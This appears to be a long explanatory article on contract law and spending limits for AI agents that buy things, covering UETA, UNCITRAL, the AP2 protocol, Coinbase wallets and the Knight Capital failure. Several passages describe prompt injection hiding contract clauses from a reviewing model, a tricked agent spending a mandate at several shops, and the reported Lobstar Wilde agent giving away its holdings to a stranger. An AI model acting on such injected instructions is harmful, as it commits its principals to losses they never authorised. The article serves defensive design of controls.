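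DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June. It adds that California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

A Chinese case dealt more directly with whether an AI system can commit a company to something. A chatbot invented a university campus and, when the user objected, wrote that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, explains that the court did not treat the promise as an expression of the developer's intent, because AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's agent.

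That reasoning might not protect a company whose agent buys supplies. Few people would expect a developer to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong address, but a supplier who receives an order from a purchasing agent has good reason to take it seriously. None of these three rulings enforced a contract made by software, though legislation on such contracts long predates today's AI agents.

### How software makes a contract

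The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 of West Virginia's version lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. The term "electronic agent" covers simple ordering systems as well as AI agents.

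Suppose a carmaker's stock system detects that brake pads are running low and orders 5,000 at $10 each. The supplier's system checks the price and confirms. The order is an offer and the confirmation is an acceptance, so the companies now have a $50,000 contract, even if both offices are closed. The intention that contract law normally requires comes from the people who chose to program and use the machines. Section 14 leaves the rest to ordinary contract law, so an order that specified no quantity could still be unenforceable.

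In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar template for national laws, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. It has force only in countries that have enacted it. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, an automated action is attributed according to whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they didn't agree on one, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. A surprising outcome alone does not change the attribution.

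In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. The Hangzhou court started from a similar premise but concluded that the chatbot's promise bound nobody. The two positions are compatible if the Hangzhou developer was using its chatbot to answer questions and not to make contracts. A company that gives an agent a supplier list and a budget could hardly claim that it wasn't using the agent to make contracts.

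### Relief for mistakes

Section 10 of UETA gives some protection to people who make mistakes when dealing with software. For example, a buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's ordering system can cancel if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A confirmation screen showing the order is enough to remove the right to cancel.

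A company whose agent orders 1,000 units instead of 100 usually has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is most helpful when the other side had reason to know of the error. The model law's optional Article 8 similarly prevents the other party from relying on an automated action that the company could not reasonably have expected, provided the other party knew or should have known that the company did not expect it. A buyer offered a $20,000 machine for $20 should realise that something is wrong, but a buyer offered it for $17,000 would probably assume that the seller was giving a discount.

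Contracts based on plausible errors are therefore the hardest to get out of, and language models are good at producing plausible text. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports on a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer. If the offer looked reasonable, the dealer would have trouble showing that the customer should have recognised it as a mistake.

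A company also can't count on a recovery window like the 48 hours Railway now allows after a deletion. Once both sides have agreed to a contract, either generally needs a legal ground or a cancellation clause to withdraw.

### Actual and apparent authority

Suppose a company privately tells its purchasing manager never to sign anything above $500, and the manager signs a $3,000 order. The manager lacked *actual authority*, the power the company had really given. But the company had given the manager a job title and a purchasing email address, and had paid for similar orders before. If these facts led the supplier to reasonably believe the manager could sign, the manager had *apparent authority*, which depends on what the company shows outsiders. The company would then have to honour the order, although it might recover its loss from the manager.

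Agency law developed for people, so it is unsettled how far apparent authority applies to software. UNCITRAL's guide does not change the law of agency. But a company could be bound under either approach a court might take. If the court treats the agent as having apparent authority, the supplier can rely on how the company presented the agent. If the court treats the agent as a tool, the company placed the order itself, and its private instruction to the tool is irrelevant.

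Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists other arguments a customer could make even if the software lacked authority. One is *estoppel*, which can stop a company from going back on a statement that someone relied on. A company decides where its chatbot appears, what branding surrounds it and what it can do, and a court would judge the customer's reliance in that setting. Mondaq also cautions that making a chatbot available does not make it reasonable to rely on everything it writes. For example, a supplier who received a ten-year order for a thousand times the usual quantity should probably confirm it with a person at the company before relying on it.

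A $500 limit written into an agent's instructions is therefore weak protection. If the agent exceeds it, a supplier who did not know about the limit may still be able to enforce the deal. The company cannot recover its loss from the software, though it may have a claim against the software's vendor, depending on their contract.

### Making the limit work outside the company

A company can tell suppliers what its agent may agree to. The notice should be in the agent's first message and name the person who can approve larger contracts. A notice elsewhere on the company's website might not help, since having the correct rule on another page did not help Air Canada. However, a court may expect a business to read more carefully than a grieving passenger. Legal 500 lists the effect of warnings and disclaimers among the open questions.

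The company then has to follow its own notice. If it pays for twenty orders above the limit without complaint, the supplier can reasonably conclude that the notice no longer applies. Publishing the limit also gives suppliers a reason to quote just under it, at $499. The company could avoid this by stating that the agent can only negotiate and that no contract exists until a named person signs. This is the safest wording, but it means the agent can't make even small purchases alone.

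The company can agree on a procedure with regular suppliers in advance. A framework contract might specify that an order above $500 counts as the company's only if it carries a code from the finance manager. Article 7 of the model law would give effect to such a procedure. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms for automated contracts between businesses, though its May version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

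A company can also withhold the key an agent would need to sign a contract. A *digital signature* uses two linked keys. The private key creates the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If a separate signing service holds the private key, the agent has to submit the final text to that service, which checks the terms and either signs or refers the contract to a person. The signature covers the exact text, so it no longer matches if someone changes the price afterwards.

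But many contracts don't need this kind of signature. An email with the word "agreed" or a click on "I accept" can be enough, so an agent without the key could still commit the company through its mailbox or browser. The company should therefore block the agent from accepting terms by email or on websites and, in case the block fails, tell suppliers that it makes contracts only with that signature.

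### A $200 contract that passes a $500 limit

A company also has to decide what its signing service will measure, and price is a poor choice. Suppose an agent finds a data storage service for $200 a month. The contract has these terms:

- It lasts five years, with no right to leave early.
- It renews for another five years unless the company cancels at least 90 days before the end.
- The company gives an uncapped *indemnity*, a promise to cover the supplier's losses from any claim connected with the company's data.

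A $500 per-action limit allows this contract, because each payment is $200. A $5,000 limit on payments in any 24 hours allows it too, since the payments are a month apart. Payment authorisations, which limit what a seller can charge, do not solve the problem, because a company that blocks a charge still owes the money.

The company has committed to 60 payments totaling $12,000, which is 24 times the limit. If the price rose by 5% a year, the total would be about $13,260. If nobody remembers to cancel in the fifth year, the original $12,000 becomes $24,000.

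The indemnity could cost far more. If customers' records leaked and they won $3 million from the supplier, the company might owe all of it, 250 times what it agreed to pay for the service in the first term. Even if such a claim had only a one in 1,000 chance each year, the expected cost over five years would be about $15,000, more than the storage itself. But nobody would know that probability when the agent signs.

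Even a contract with a price of zero can be costly. A free trial could contain the same indemnity, and an agent settling a dispute could give up a $50,000 claim without paying anything. Price can also overstate how much a company is committing to. A $500 limit stops a $600 order for office chairs, even if the company can have them collected for free within 60 days and get a full refund.

### Six terms to measure

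The ceiling below measures the commitment directly. The figures are for a small company and are a matter of judgement.

| Term | How to measure it | A person decides if it is | The storage contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | All payments over the term, plus one automatic renewal; an open-ended contract counts as 12 months | More than $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Duration | Time until the company can leave, assuming it misses one deadline to cancel | More than 12 months | 10 years |
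| Exit cost | The most the company would owe if it left the day after signing | More than $500 | $12,000 |
| Uncapped liability | Any promise to pay with no stated maximum | Present | Present |
| Exclusivity | Any promise to buy from, sell to or work with only one party | Present | Absent |
| Waiver of rights | Any surrender of a claim, of ownership or of access to the courts | Present | Absent |

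The storage contract fails on four terms, and failing on any one would be enough to send it to a person. The chairs would pass. A $150-a-month subscription that the company can cancel on a month's notice would also pass if it had no uncapped liability, exclusivity or waiver, since its total value would be $1,800 and exiting would cost about $150.

Exit cost is the closest of the six terms to a residual loss, because it measures what the company would lose by reversing its decision immediately. It would also settle the argument over the office lease, which the company could leave on two months' notice for $6,000. But it cannot replace the other terms. A contract that costs nothing to leave may still have transferred ownership of a design on the day the agent signed it, and leaving does not necessarily end an indemnity for earlier events.

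The last three terms have no threshold because their cost depends on later events. If a contract requires a bakery to buy all its flour from one supplier, the harm depends on how much cheaper other flour becomes. A liability with a stated maximum is easier to handle because the company can add the maximum to both the total value and the exit cost.

Contracts also need a different running total from payments or emails. A payment limit can add up the last 24 hours, but a five-year contract signed in January still binds the company in June. The company should total the exit costs of all active contracts its agents have signed, and require a person's approval for any new contract that would bring the total above, for example, $5,000. Agents could then sign ten contracts with exit costs of $480 each, but the eleventh would bring the total to $5,280 and need approval. This also makes it harder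 for agents to avoid review by splitting a large commitment into smaller contracts. Agents can sign more contracts as existing ones expire or become cheaper to leave.

### Who reads the contract

Ordinary code can compare $12,000 with $500, but it cannot reliably find an indemnity clause on page 14 of a contract. A language model might miss it too, and the supplier who wrote the contract could use prompt injection to hide it from the model.

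The company can avoid most of this by letting agents sign contracts alone only when they use its own template. Lawyers write the fixed clauses once, with no exclusivity, waiver or uncapped liability, and the agent fills in the price, quantity and dates. The signing service checks those entries and confirms that nothing else has changed.

Many suppliers insist on their own terms, especially for online software, and those terms often include a waiver, such as a promise to use private arbitration instead of the courts. If a person had to review every waiver, an agent would have to stop at many "I accept" buttons. Instead, a lawyer can approve a supplier's standard terms once, and the signing service can store a *hash*, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Agents may then place orders under those terms, within the numerical limits, until the hash no longer matches.

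This fails if the approved terms let the supplier change them later without a new agreement. The supplier could then bind the company to an indemnity its lawyer never read. The lawyer should reject such a clause, or approve it only if the company can end the contract without charge before a change takes effect.

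## Spending limits for agents that buy things

A company can write to its regular suppliers about what its agent may agree to, but a shopper whose agent might buy from any of a thousand websites can't notify them all, so the limit has to be attached to the payment. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, points out that online payment systems are built on the assumption that a person is present at the checkout. They therefore do little to support such limits.

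Google announced one solution, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It is a set of rules for the messages that agents, shops and payment companies exchange. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the company handed AP2 over so that the protocol would not depend on any one platform.

### A purchase while the user is away

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, describes how an agent can buy something after its user has left. The accompanying AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of a pair of gold trainers that cost $199, with a limit of $200. The purchase has seven steps:

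1. The agent drafts two authorisations, which AP2 calls *open mandates*. One covers the goods and the seller, and the other covers the payment.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software with no AI model, shows both drafts to the user. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. Each mandate names the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
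3. The user leaves. The agent finds the trainers, and the shop sends it a signed checkout with the item, the price and the returns policy.
4. The agent signs a *closed* version of each mandate, which contains a hash of that exact checkout.
5. The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the user's limits and releases a token to pay for this checkout.
6. The shop compares the goods and the seller with the user's limits. Its payment processor confirms that the token matches the checkout and takes the payment.
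7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign the open mandates with its own key after the user consents. The shop then has to trust that company's word that the user consented.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits on payment, and the checkout specification adds limits on sellers and goods. The examples below come from AP2's documentation.

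| Limit | Example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one payment | At most $200 | The credential provider and, if involved, the card network |
| Repeated payments | Once a month, up to 12 times, and $1,000 in total | The same |
| Payee and payment method | One named shop, and one card or bank account | The same |
| Payment date | 31 March to 30 April 2026 | The same |
| Seller and goods | Either of two shops; one pair of shoes in red or blue, and one pair of socks | The shop |
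| Expiry | One hour after signing | Everyone who verifies the mandate |

All these checks must run in ordinary code. If the code encounters a type of limit it does not recognise, it must treat that limit as violated. The shop or credential provider can then ask the user to approve the purchase in person. AP2 is this strict because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every language model as a possible attacker. A tricked agent might still buy the wrong colour, but only from the listed goods and for no more than $200.

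The code can enforce only the limits it can check against a purchase. Another of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number of tickets and the price, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if somebody first lists the acceptable seats by product code. Mastercard's related system, Verifiable Intent, has the same limitation. Software can enforce its numerical limits, but its descriptive fields only provide information, according to *Verifiable Intent*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's introduction.

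AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about the units for spending limits. It defines the limit on one payment in whole cents, so $200 is 20000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. It defines the total budget as a "number" with no stated unit and gives 1000.00 as an example. A developer who enters 100000, meaning $1,000 in cents, could authorise $100,000 if the wallet interprets the figure as dollars.

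After the purchase, the mandates and receipts remain as evidence. Anyone settling a dispute can recompute the hashes to confirm that the user's limits, the agent's order and the shop's checkout belong together. AP2 leaves others to decide how long to keep these records and who bears the loss.

### Mastercard's and Coinbase's schemes

Mastercard promised that Agent Pay, its programme for purchases by agents, would give consumers "complete control over what the agent is allowed to purchase". It planned to enable all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, starting with customers of Citi and U.S. Bank. Enabling a card is a smaller step than putting signed limits on it, and Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, its tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised, only in March 2026. Fourez (2026) wrote in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that Mastercard had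 published the specification and some initial code, and would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay "in the coming months".

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase builds spending limits into the agent's wallet. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes a cap on each transaction and another on each session's total spending. According to Coinbase's documentation, the wallet holds stablecoins, which are crypto-assets designed to keep a constant value (usually one dollar), and enforces its limits before any transaction. The private key stays in Coinbase's systems, so a tricked agent cannot copy it and pay from somewhere else.

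Coinbase's caps work without cooperation from shops, whereas AP2 needs shops to check the goods. But Coinbase's caps limit only the amount spent. The session cap also depends on what ends a session, which neither the launch post nor the product page specifies. If an agent with a $100 session cap can start a new session at any time, it can spend $1,000 over ten sessions.

Coinbase's scheme was the furthest along of the three, with the wallet offered for immediate use in February 2026. AP2's sample agents simulate the payment companies, so developers can watch a purchase without moving any money. The FIDO Alliance is still turning the contributions from Google and Mastercard into a standard, in a working group whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa.

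### Getting the money back

AP2 works with any payment method, but the same $200 limit allows very different losses depending on which one the agent uses.

*Cards* offer the most protection. A cardholder can dispute a charge with the bank that issued the card, and the bank can take the money back from the seller's bank while the seller contests the claim. Typical grounds are that the goods never arrived, differed from their description, or were bought without authorisation. An agent's mistake may fit none of these. If the agent buys red shoes when the user wanted blue, and the signed mandate allowed either, the shop has proof that the user authorised the purchase. AP2's evidence therefore protects users against an agent that exceeds its limits but helps the seller when the agent makes a poor choice within them. The user's better remedy is then the returns policy. The example checkout includes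 "30-day returns" in the text the shop signs, so the shop could not easily deny that term later.

*Bank transfers* are harder to reverse. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but this usually works only if the money is still in the account and the recipient agrees. After an instant transfer, the recipient may move the money within minutes. Some countries require banks to compensate victims of certain frauds, but those rules don't cover an agent's mistake, such as mistyping an account number.

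Blockchain transfers usually have no reversal procedure. A blockchain is a shared ledger run by many computers, and no bank can cancel a confirmed entry, so the sender has to ask the recipient to send the money back. The company behind a stablecoin can often freeze tokens, but that doesn't by itself return them. Because confirmed transfers are so hard to undo, Coinbase screens them against sanctions lists before submitting them to the blockchain.

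Refunds are also poorly standardised for agents that pay through x402, a protocol Coinbase's wallet uses for automatic payments between programs. A website answers the agent's request with a price, the agent sends a signed payment, and the website confirms it. *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), a draft proposal, points out that the basic specification defines these three messages but no standard sequence for what comes before or after them, such as a reversal. An auditor who has only the receipts may be unable to tell whether a refund was legitimate.

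The "Lobstar Wilde" transfer of February 2026 may illustrate the need for spending limits. These details come from press accounts and still need checking against the blockchain's public record. Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with its own crypto wallet and an account on X. A stranger asked it for a few hundred dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, and it reportedly sent its entire holding of a token named after itself, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars at market prices. Its developer could not recall the transfer. Even a generous limit on each payment would have stopped it, if the wallet had valued the token correctly.

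Some wallets offer compensation for some losses. MetaMask's *Architecture* advertises a conditional guarantee of up to $10,000 a month for losses on transactions that MetaMask's security system deemed safe. A customer with a covered loss of $50,000 would still lose $40,000. Because the guarantee depends on the system's assessment, it may not cover a gift sent by mistake.

A user can account for these differences by using AP2 to limit which payment methods an agent may use. For example, a household could let its agent spend $200 by card while the user is away, but require a person to approve every bank or blockchain transfer.

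### Choosing a number

Suppose a household and a firm both want to cap what an agent can spend in one payment. The table compares four methods, using round numbers.

| | Household | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending | $4,000 | $2 million |
| Cash | $6,000 | $3 million |
| All assets, including property | $306,000 | $40 million |
| **An absolute cap of $500** | 12.5% of a month's spending | 0.025% of a month's spending |
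| **5% of all assets** | $15,300 | $2 million |
| **5% of cash** | $300 | $150,000 |
| **5% of monthly spending** | $200 | $100,000 |

No single dollar limit suits both the firm and the household. If the firm makes 4,000 payments a month, they average $500, so a $200 cap would delay much of its ordinary business. A $100,000 cap would let the household's agent commit more than 16 times the family's cash.

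A spending limit based on a share of assets is misleading for anyone who owns property. The household's home makes up $300,000 of its assets, but the family can't use it to cover a mistaken purchase next week. A limit of five percent of all assets would allow a payment two and a half times the household's savings. A share of cash is better, though the figure jumps on payday. Monthly spending is steadier and reflects how much the household or firm normally buys.

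But a share of spending is too generous to the firm. An agent does not become more reliable because its owner is bigger, and a manager can check a $100,000 payment about as quickly as a $1,000 one. The firm should ask when a check is worth its cost. If *A* is the amount, *p* the chance that the payment is wrong, *u* the share of a wrong payment that nobody recovers, and *c* the cost of a check, then checking pays for itself when

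*A* × *p* × *u* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes five minutes of a manager's time, worth $5, and one payment in 1,000 is wrong. For blockchain transfers, where the firm recovers nothing, *u* is 1 and the firm should check payments above $5,000. For card payments, if the firm recovers 80%, *u* is 0.2 and the threshold is $25,000. Both thresholds assume that the manager catches every error, and they double if the manager catches only half. But fraudsters target large payments, so *p* probably rises with the amount, which would lower the thresholds.

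The same formula would let the household's agent send $5,000 over a blockchain unchecked, because it treats a $5,000 loss as only 25 times worse than a $200 one. For a family with $6,000 in cash, the larger loss is much worse than that. A sensible limit is therefore the lower of the amount at which checking pays for itself and the most the owner can comfortably lose. The household's limit would be $200, and the firm's would be $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the payment method.

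Past purchases can help test whether a spending limit is practical. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a system that tracks an agent's accumulated risk, sets thresholds for things such as the number of tool calls at the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs. If 95% of a household's purchases were for $200 or less and its agent made 40 purchases a month, a $200 limit would leave about two a month for the household to approve. However, past purchases only show what the household normally spends, so they can't establish how much it can afford to lose.

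RATION also raises such a threshold by half each time it interrupts the agent. If a $200 spending cap worked that way, it would exceed $1,000 after four interruptions. RATION doesn't raise limits that the user states, such as at most $200 per transfer, and enforces them by blocking the call. A spending cap should be treated as this kind of limit.

The household also needs a monthly limit, since 20 purchases at the $200 cap would equal everything it normally spends in a month. A limit of $400, or 10% of monthly spending, would allow two purchases at the cap or many small ones.

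### When prices move

Inflation gradually tightens a spending cap set in dollars. At 3% a year, goods that cost $500 today will cost about $672 in ten years, so a $500 cap would block purchases it used to allow. The owner can review the figure every January or link it to a published price index. Both methods are compatible with a fixed ceiling, because the increase does not depend on the agent's record.

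A limit set as a share of monthly spending adjusts automatically, but the agent's own purchases can raise it. Suppose a household spends $3,000 a month without the agent and lets the agent spend 25% of the previous month's total. If the agent spends its full allowance each month, the allowance is $750 in the first month, $937.50 in the second and about $984 in the third, and it approaches $1,000 without anyone changing the rule. Leaving the agent's purchases out of the calculation prevents this.

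Under AP2, a payment must be in the same currency as its spending limit, so a mandate for $200 does not permit a €150 purchase. This avoids disputes about exchange rates, but a family that travels will need a second mandate in euros, and two separate limits do not enforce a single overall limit. A wallet could enforce one by converting every payment to dollars at the time of purchase, as long as the agent does not choose the rate.

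Crypto-assets can change in price within hours. If a token is worth $2, a cap of 100 tokens lets an agent spend $200, but if the price doubles, the same cap allows $400. If the price instead falls to $0.50, a $200 cap lets the agent spend 400 tokens, which would be worth $800 if the price returned to $2. An attacker might also push down the quoted price of a rarely traded token to make a large transfer look small. Using both caps, and stopping at whichever is reached first, limits each problem.

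The quoted value of a rarely traded token can also far exceed what anyone would pay for a large quantity. The recipient of the Lobstar Wilde tokens reportedly sold them for a small fraction of their market value. If the wallet can't find a reliable price, it should refer the transaction to a person. Stablecoins avoid most of these problems, though they can lose their fixed value in a crisis.

### What a spending cap misses

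Cheap purchases with large effects pass any reasonable spending cap. A $15 analytics service may require a company to upload its customer list. This problem is more common when agents pay other programs, because they are often buying an action. An agent might pay five cents for a service that emails 10,000 people, and only the five cents would count toward the payment limit. Coinbase's caps on amounts would not help here, but AP2's list of permitted goods would, since the user could leave that service off.

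*Subscriptions* are small recurring payments that can continue long after everyone has forgotten them. Twenty subscriptions at $15 a month cost $3,600 a year, though each payment is far below $200. A free trial that becomes a $49 monthly charge is worse, because the price at checkout is zero. AP2 can limit how often an agent reuses a payment mandate, but that does not show whether the seller's terms include automatic renewal. Developers could add a limit to AP2 that prohibits renewals. A shop whose software did not recognise the new limit would have to reject the agent's purchase, which is safe but would make the limit unpopular until most shops supported it. Terms such as exclusivity and uncapped liability need the separate checks that contracts require.

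The most serious gap arises when a user has several authorisations active at once, because AP2 counts a budget separately for each mandate. If a user signs five mandates of $200 over a month, while waiting for five different items to fall in price, the agent can spend $1,000 in an afternoon. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, but a request to buy something when its price drops may have to stay open for months. It also recommends that agents give users a way to manage their active mandates, which makes the total easier to see but doesn't cap it.

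Even a single-use mandate can be spent more than once. Suppose a mandate for $200 permits three shops, and a tricked agent signs a $200 purchase at each before any receipt comes back. AP2 forbids this, but makes the agent responsible for complying. Credential providers, networks and processors *may* reject the overlapping purchases but don't have to. If none of them does, the user pays $600. AP2 suggests that ordinary code check each purchase before the agent's key signs it, and anyone relying on a single-use mandate should require this check.

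Dakota, a payments company, gives each payee on an agent's mandate its own budget unless the customer sets an overall ceiling, so ten payees with $500 each would allow $5,000 in spending. To limit this total, Dakota will not let a customer add a payee unless the mandate has an overall ceiling on either the total amount or the number of payments. A ceiling on the number of payments limits total spending only if each payment also has a maximum. The rule applies to each mandate separately, so a customer with several mandates still needs a ceiling across all of them.

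The simplest way to get such a total is to limit the money available. A household can open a separate account for its agent, put $400 in it each month and give the agent no other means of payment. The agent then cannot spend more than the balance, however many mandates it holds and whichever shops it uses. The account must have no overdraft and no automatic top-up, since a card that refills whenever it falls below $50 has no monthly limit. As with a blocked charge, though, the household could still owe whatever the agent has agreed to pay.

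## Knight Capital and the rules that count totals

A separate account with a fixed balance caps an agent's spending only if every payment comes from that account. US financial regulators have long had to control totals that build up across many accounts, branches and exchanges. They require stockbrokers to cap the total value of the orders they send to market, and banks to add up a customer's cash transactions for the day. The failure of Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, on 1 August 2012 shows how much a firm can lose when its software checks orders one at a time but doesn't limit their total.

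### Four million trades from 212 orders

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to divide each customer's order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. Dividing an order is normal, because one exchange may not have enough shares on offer. But the program has to stop once the child orders have bought or sold what the customer asked for. The fault that prevented this developed over nine years:

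1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded. Nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop at the right point.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers.
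4. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached that server and switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it no longer counted the completed trades.

In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

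The individual trades were ordinary, averaging about 99 shares. The unwanted positions work out at roughly $1,660 a trade, so a limit of $10,000 per order would have allowed the average trade. The first child orders were correct, since customers wanted those shares. Identical orders sent later were wrong only because the earlier ones had already filled the parent order.

Knight checked that each order's price was within 9.5% of the best price in the market. This check did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. It would also have allowed any number of orders at a normal price. As Knight's trades accumulated, they moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

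### Limits that apply before an order leaves

The SEC had described a very similar accident 21 months earlier in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the market access rule. In the SEC's example, a program malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, but if nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

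The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers any broker with direct access to an exchange. The broker must have controls that reject an order if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The first requirement is a cumulative limit, and the second can apply to single orders or to a short burst of them.

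The rule does not set a dollar figure. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves the amount to the broker's business judgement, but the broker should be prepared to show why it chose that amount and how it meaningfully limits the possible loss. Singapore's framework for AI agents also lets each organisation choose its own payment limit, but does not call for this kind of justification.

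A broker must count orders when it sends them, before they become trades. One firm that commented on the draft rule wanted to count only completed trades and block further orders once those exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because a fast program can build up a large exposure before anyone can react. But some trading strategies complete only a small share of their orders, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate the risk. The SEC lets brokers count open orders in proportion to how likely they are to become trades. If 5% of a customer's orders normally do, the broker might count $10 million of open orders as $500,000. This discount could understate the risk when the limit is most needed, since a malfunctioning program may complete far more than its usual 5%.

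Counting at the moment of sending would also stop a tricked agent from using one AP2 mandate at several shops, because the wallet would deduct the first purchase as soon as the agent signed it.

The broker also has to block a bad order before it reaches the exchange. SEC staff rejected "chase and cancel", in which software lets the order through and immediately sends a cancellation, because the order might become a trade before the cancellation arrives.

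The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits. It can buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. The broker can't rely on a customer's assurance that it has its own controls. Applied to AI agents, the same rule would require the principal to control the limit, and would rule out relying on a check run by the company that supplies the agent.

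Sometimes the systems that enforce a limit can't share a running total. The SEC's solution is to divide the limit between them. A broker that sets a customer's limit at $1 million across five exchanges can apply a $200,000 limit at each one, which keeps the total within $1 million even if the exchanges share no data. But the customer then can't place $300,000 of orders on one exchange, even if the other four limits are unused. Similarly, a household whose agent has two wallets could put a $200 limit on each to enforce a $400 total.

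After a limit blocks an order, the broker may raise the limit if circumstances justify it, but must follow its supervisory procedures and record its reasons. This is compatible with a fixed ceiling because people make the decision. A broker that raised the limit every time an order reached it would defeat the limit's purpose, and the written reasons would help an inspector notice.

### A $2 million limit that did not stop anything

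The market access rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. The unwanted trades built up in an internal account called the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders.

The final positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the $2 million limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second. Knight lost about 7% of the positions' value, so stopping at $2 million might have cost it around $140,000, plus losses on any orders already sent. However, the account also held other kinds of trades, so a hard stop at $2 million might have interrupted normal business on a busy day.

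The SEC found that Knight had breached both of the rule's financial requirements. Knight had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically stop orders, and no adequate check for mistakes at the last point before orders reached the market. The SEC's example of such a check is comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. Most of Knight's checks came before orders entered SMARS, so they examined the 212 correct orders and not the millions that SMARS generated from them. A company whose agent can start other programs has the same problem if it checks only the agent's original request.

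Warnings did not prevent the loss. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account. The monitoring tool they used, PMON, had several weaknesses:

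- It recorded trades only after they had happened, and could not stop new orders.
- It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.
- It fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

The staff also could not quickly identify where the positions came from, because the account mixed trades from several sources. Knight had no procedures to guide them through a serious incident. While they looked for the cause, SMARS kept sending orders.

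While trying to fix the problem, engineers made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight's previous version contained the fault, so returning to it was dangerous, although this is usually the safe response and AWS's pipelines do it automatically. Knight had installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days, which can reveal problems on the updated servers but didn't help here because the dangerous server was the one Knight had not updated. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found that server.

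An automatic limit could have acted within seconds, but even a much faster human response would have been expensive. Knight's positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. If staff had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, Knight would have held about $740 million of unwanted positions and lost roughly $50 million, assuming the same 7% loss.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A company that limits its agents' actions could avoid this mistake by running a test agent that repeats a permitted action and checking that the limit stops it.

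### Three deposits at two branches

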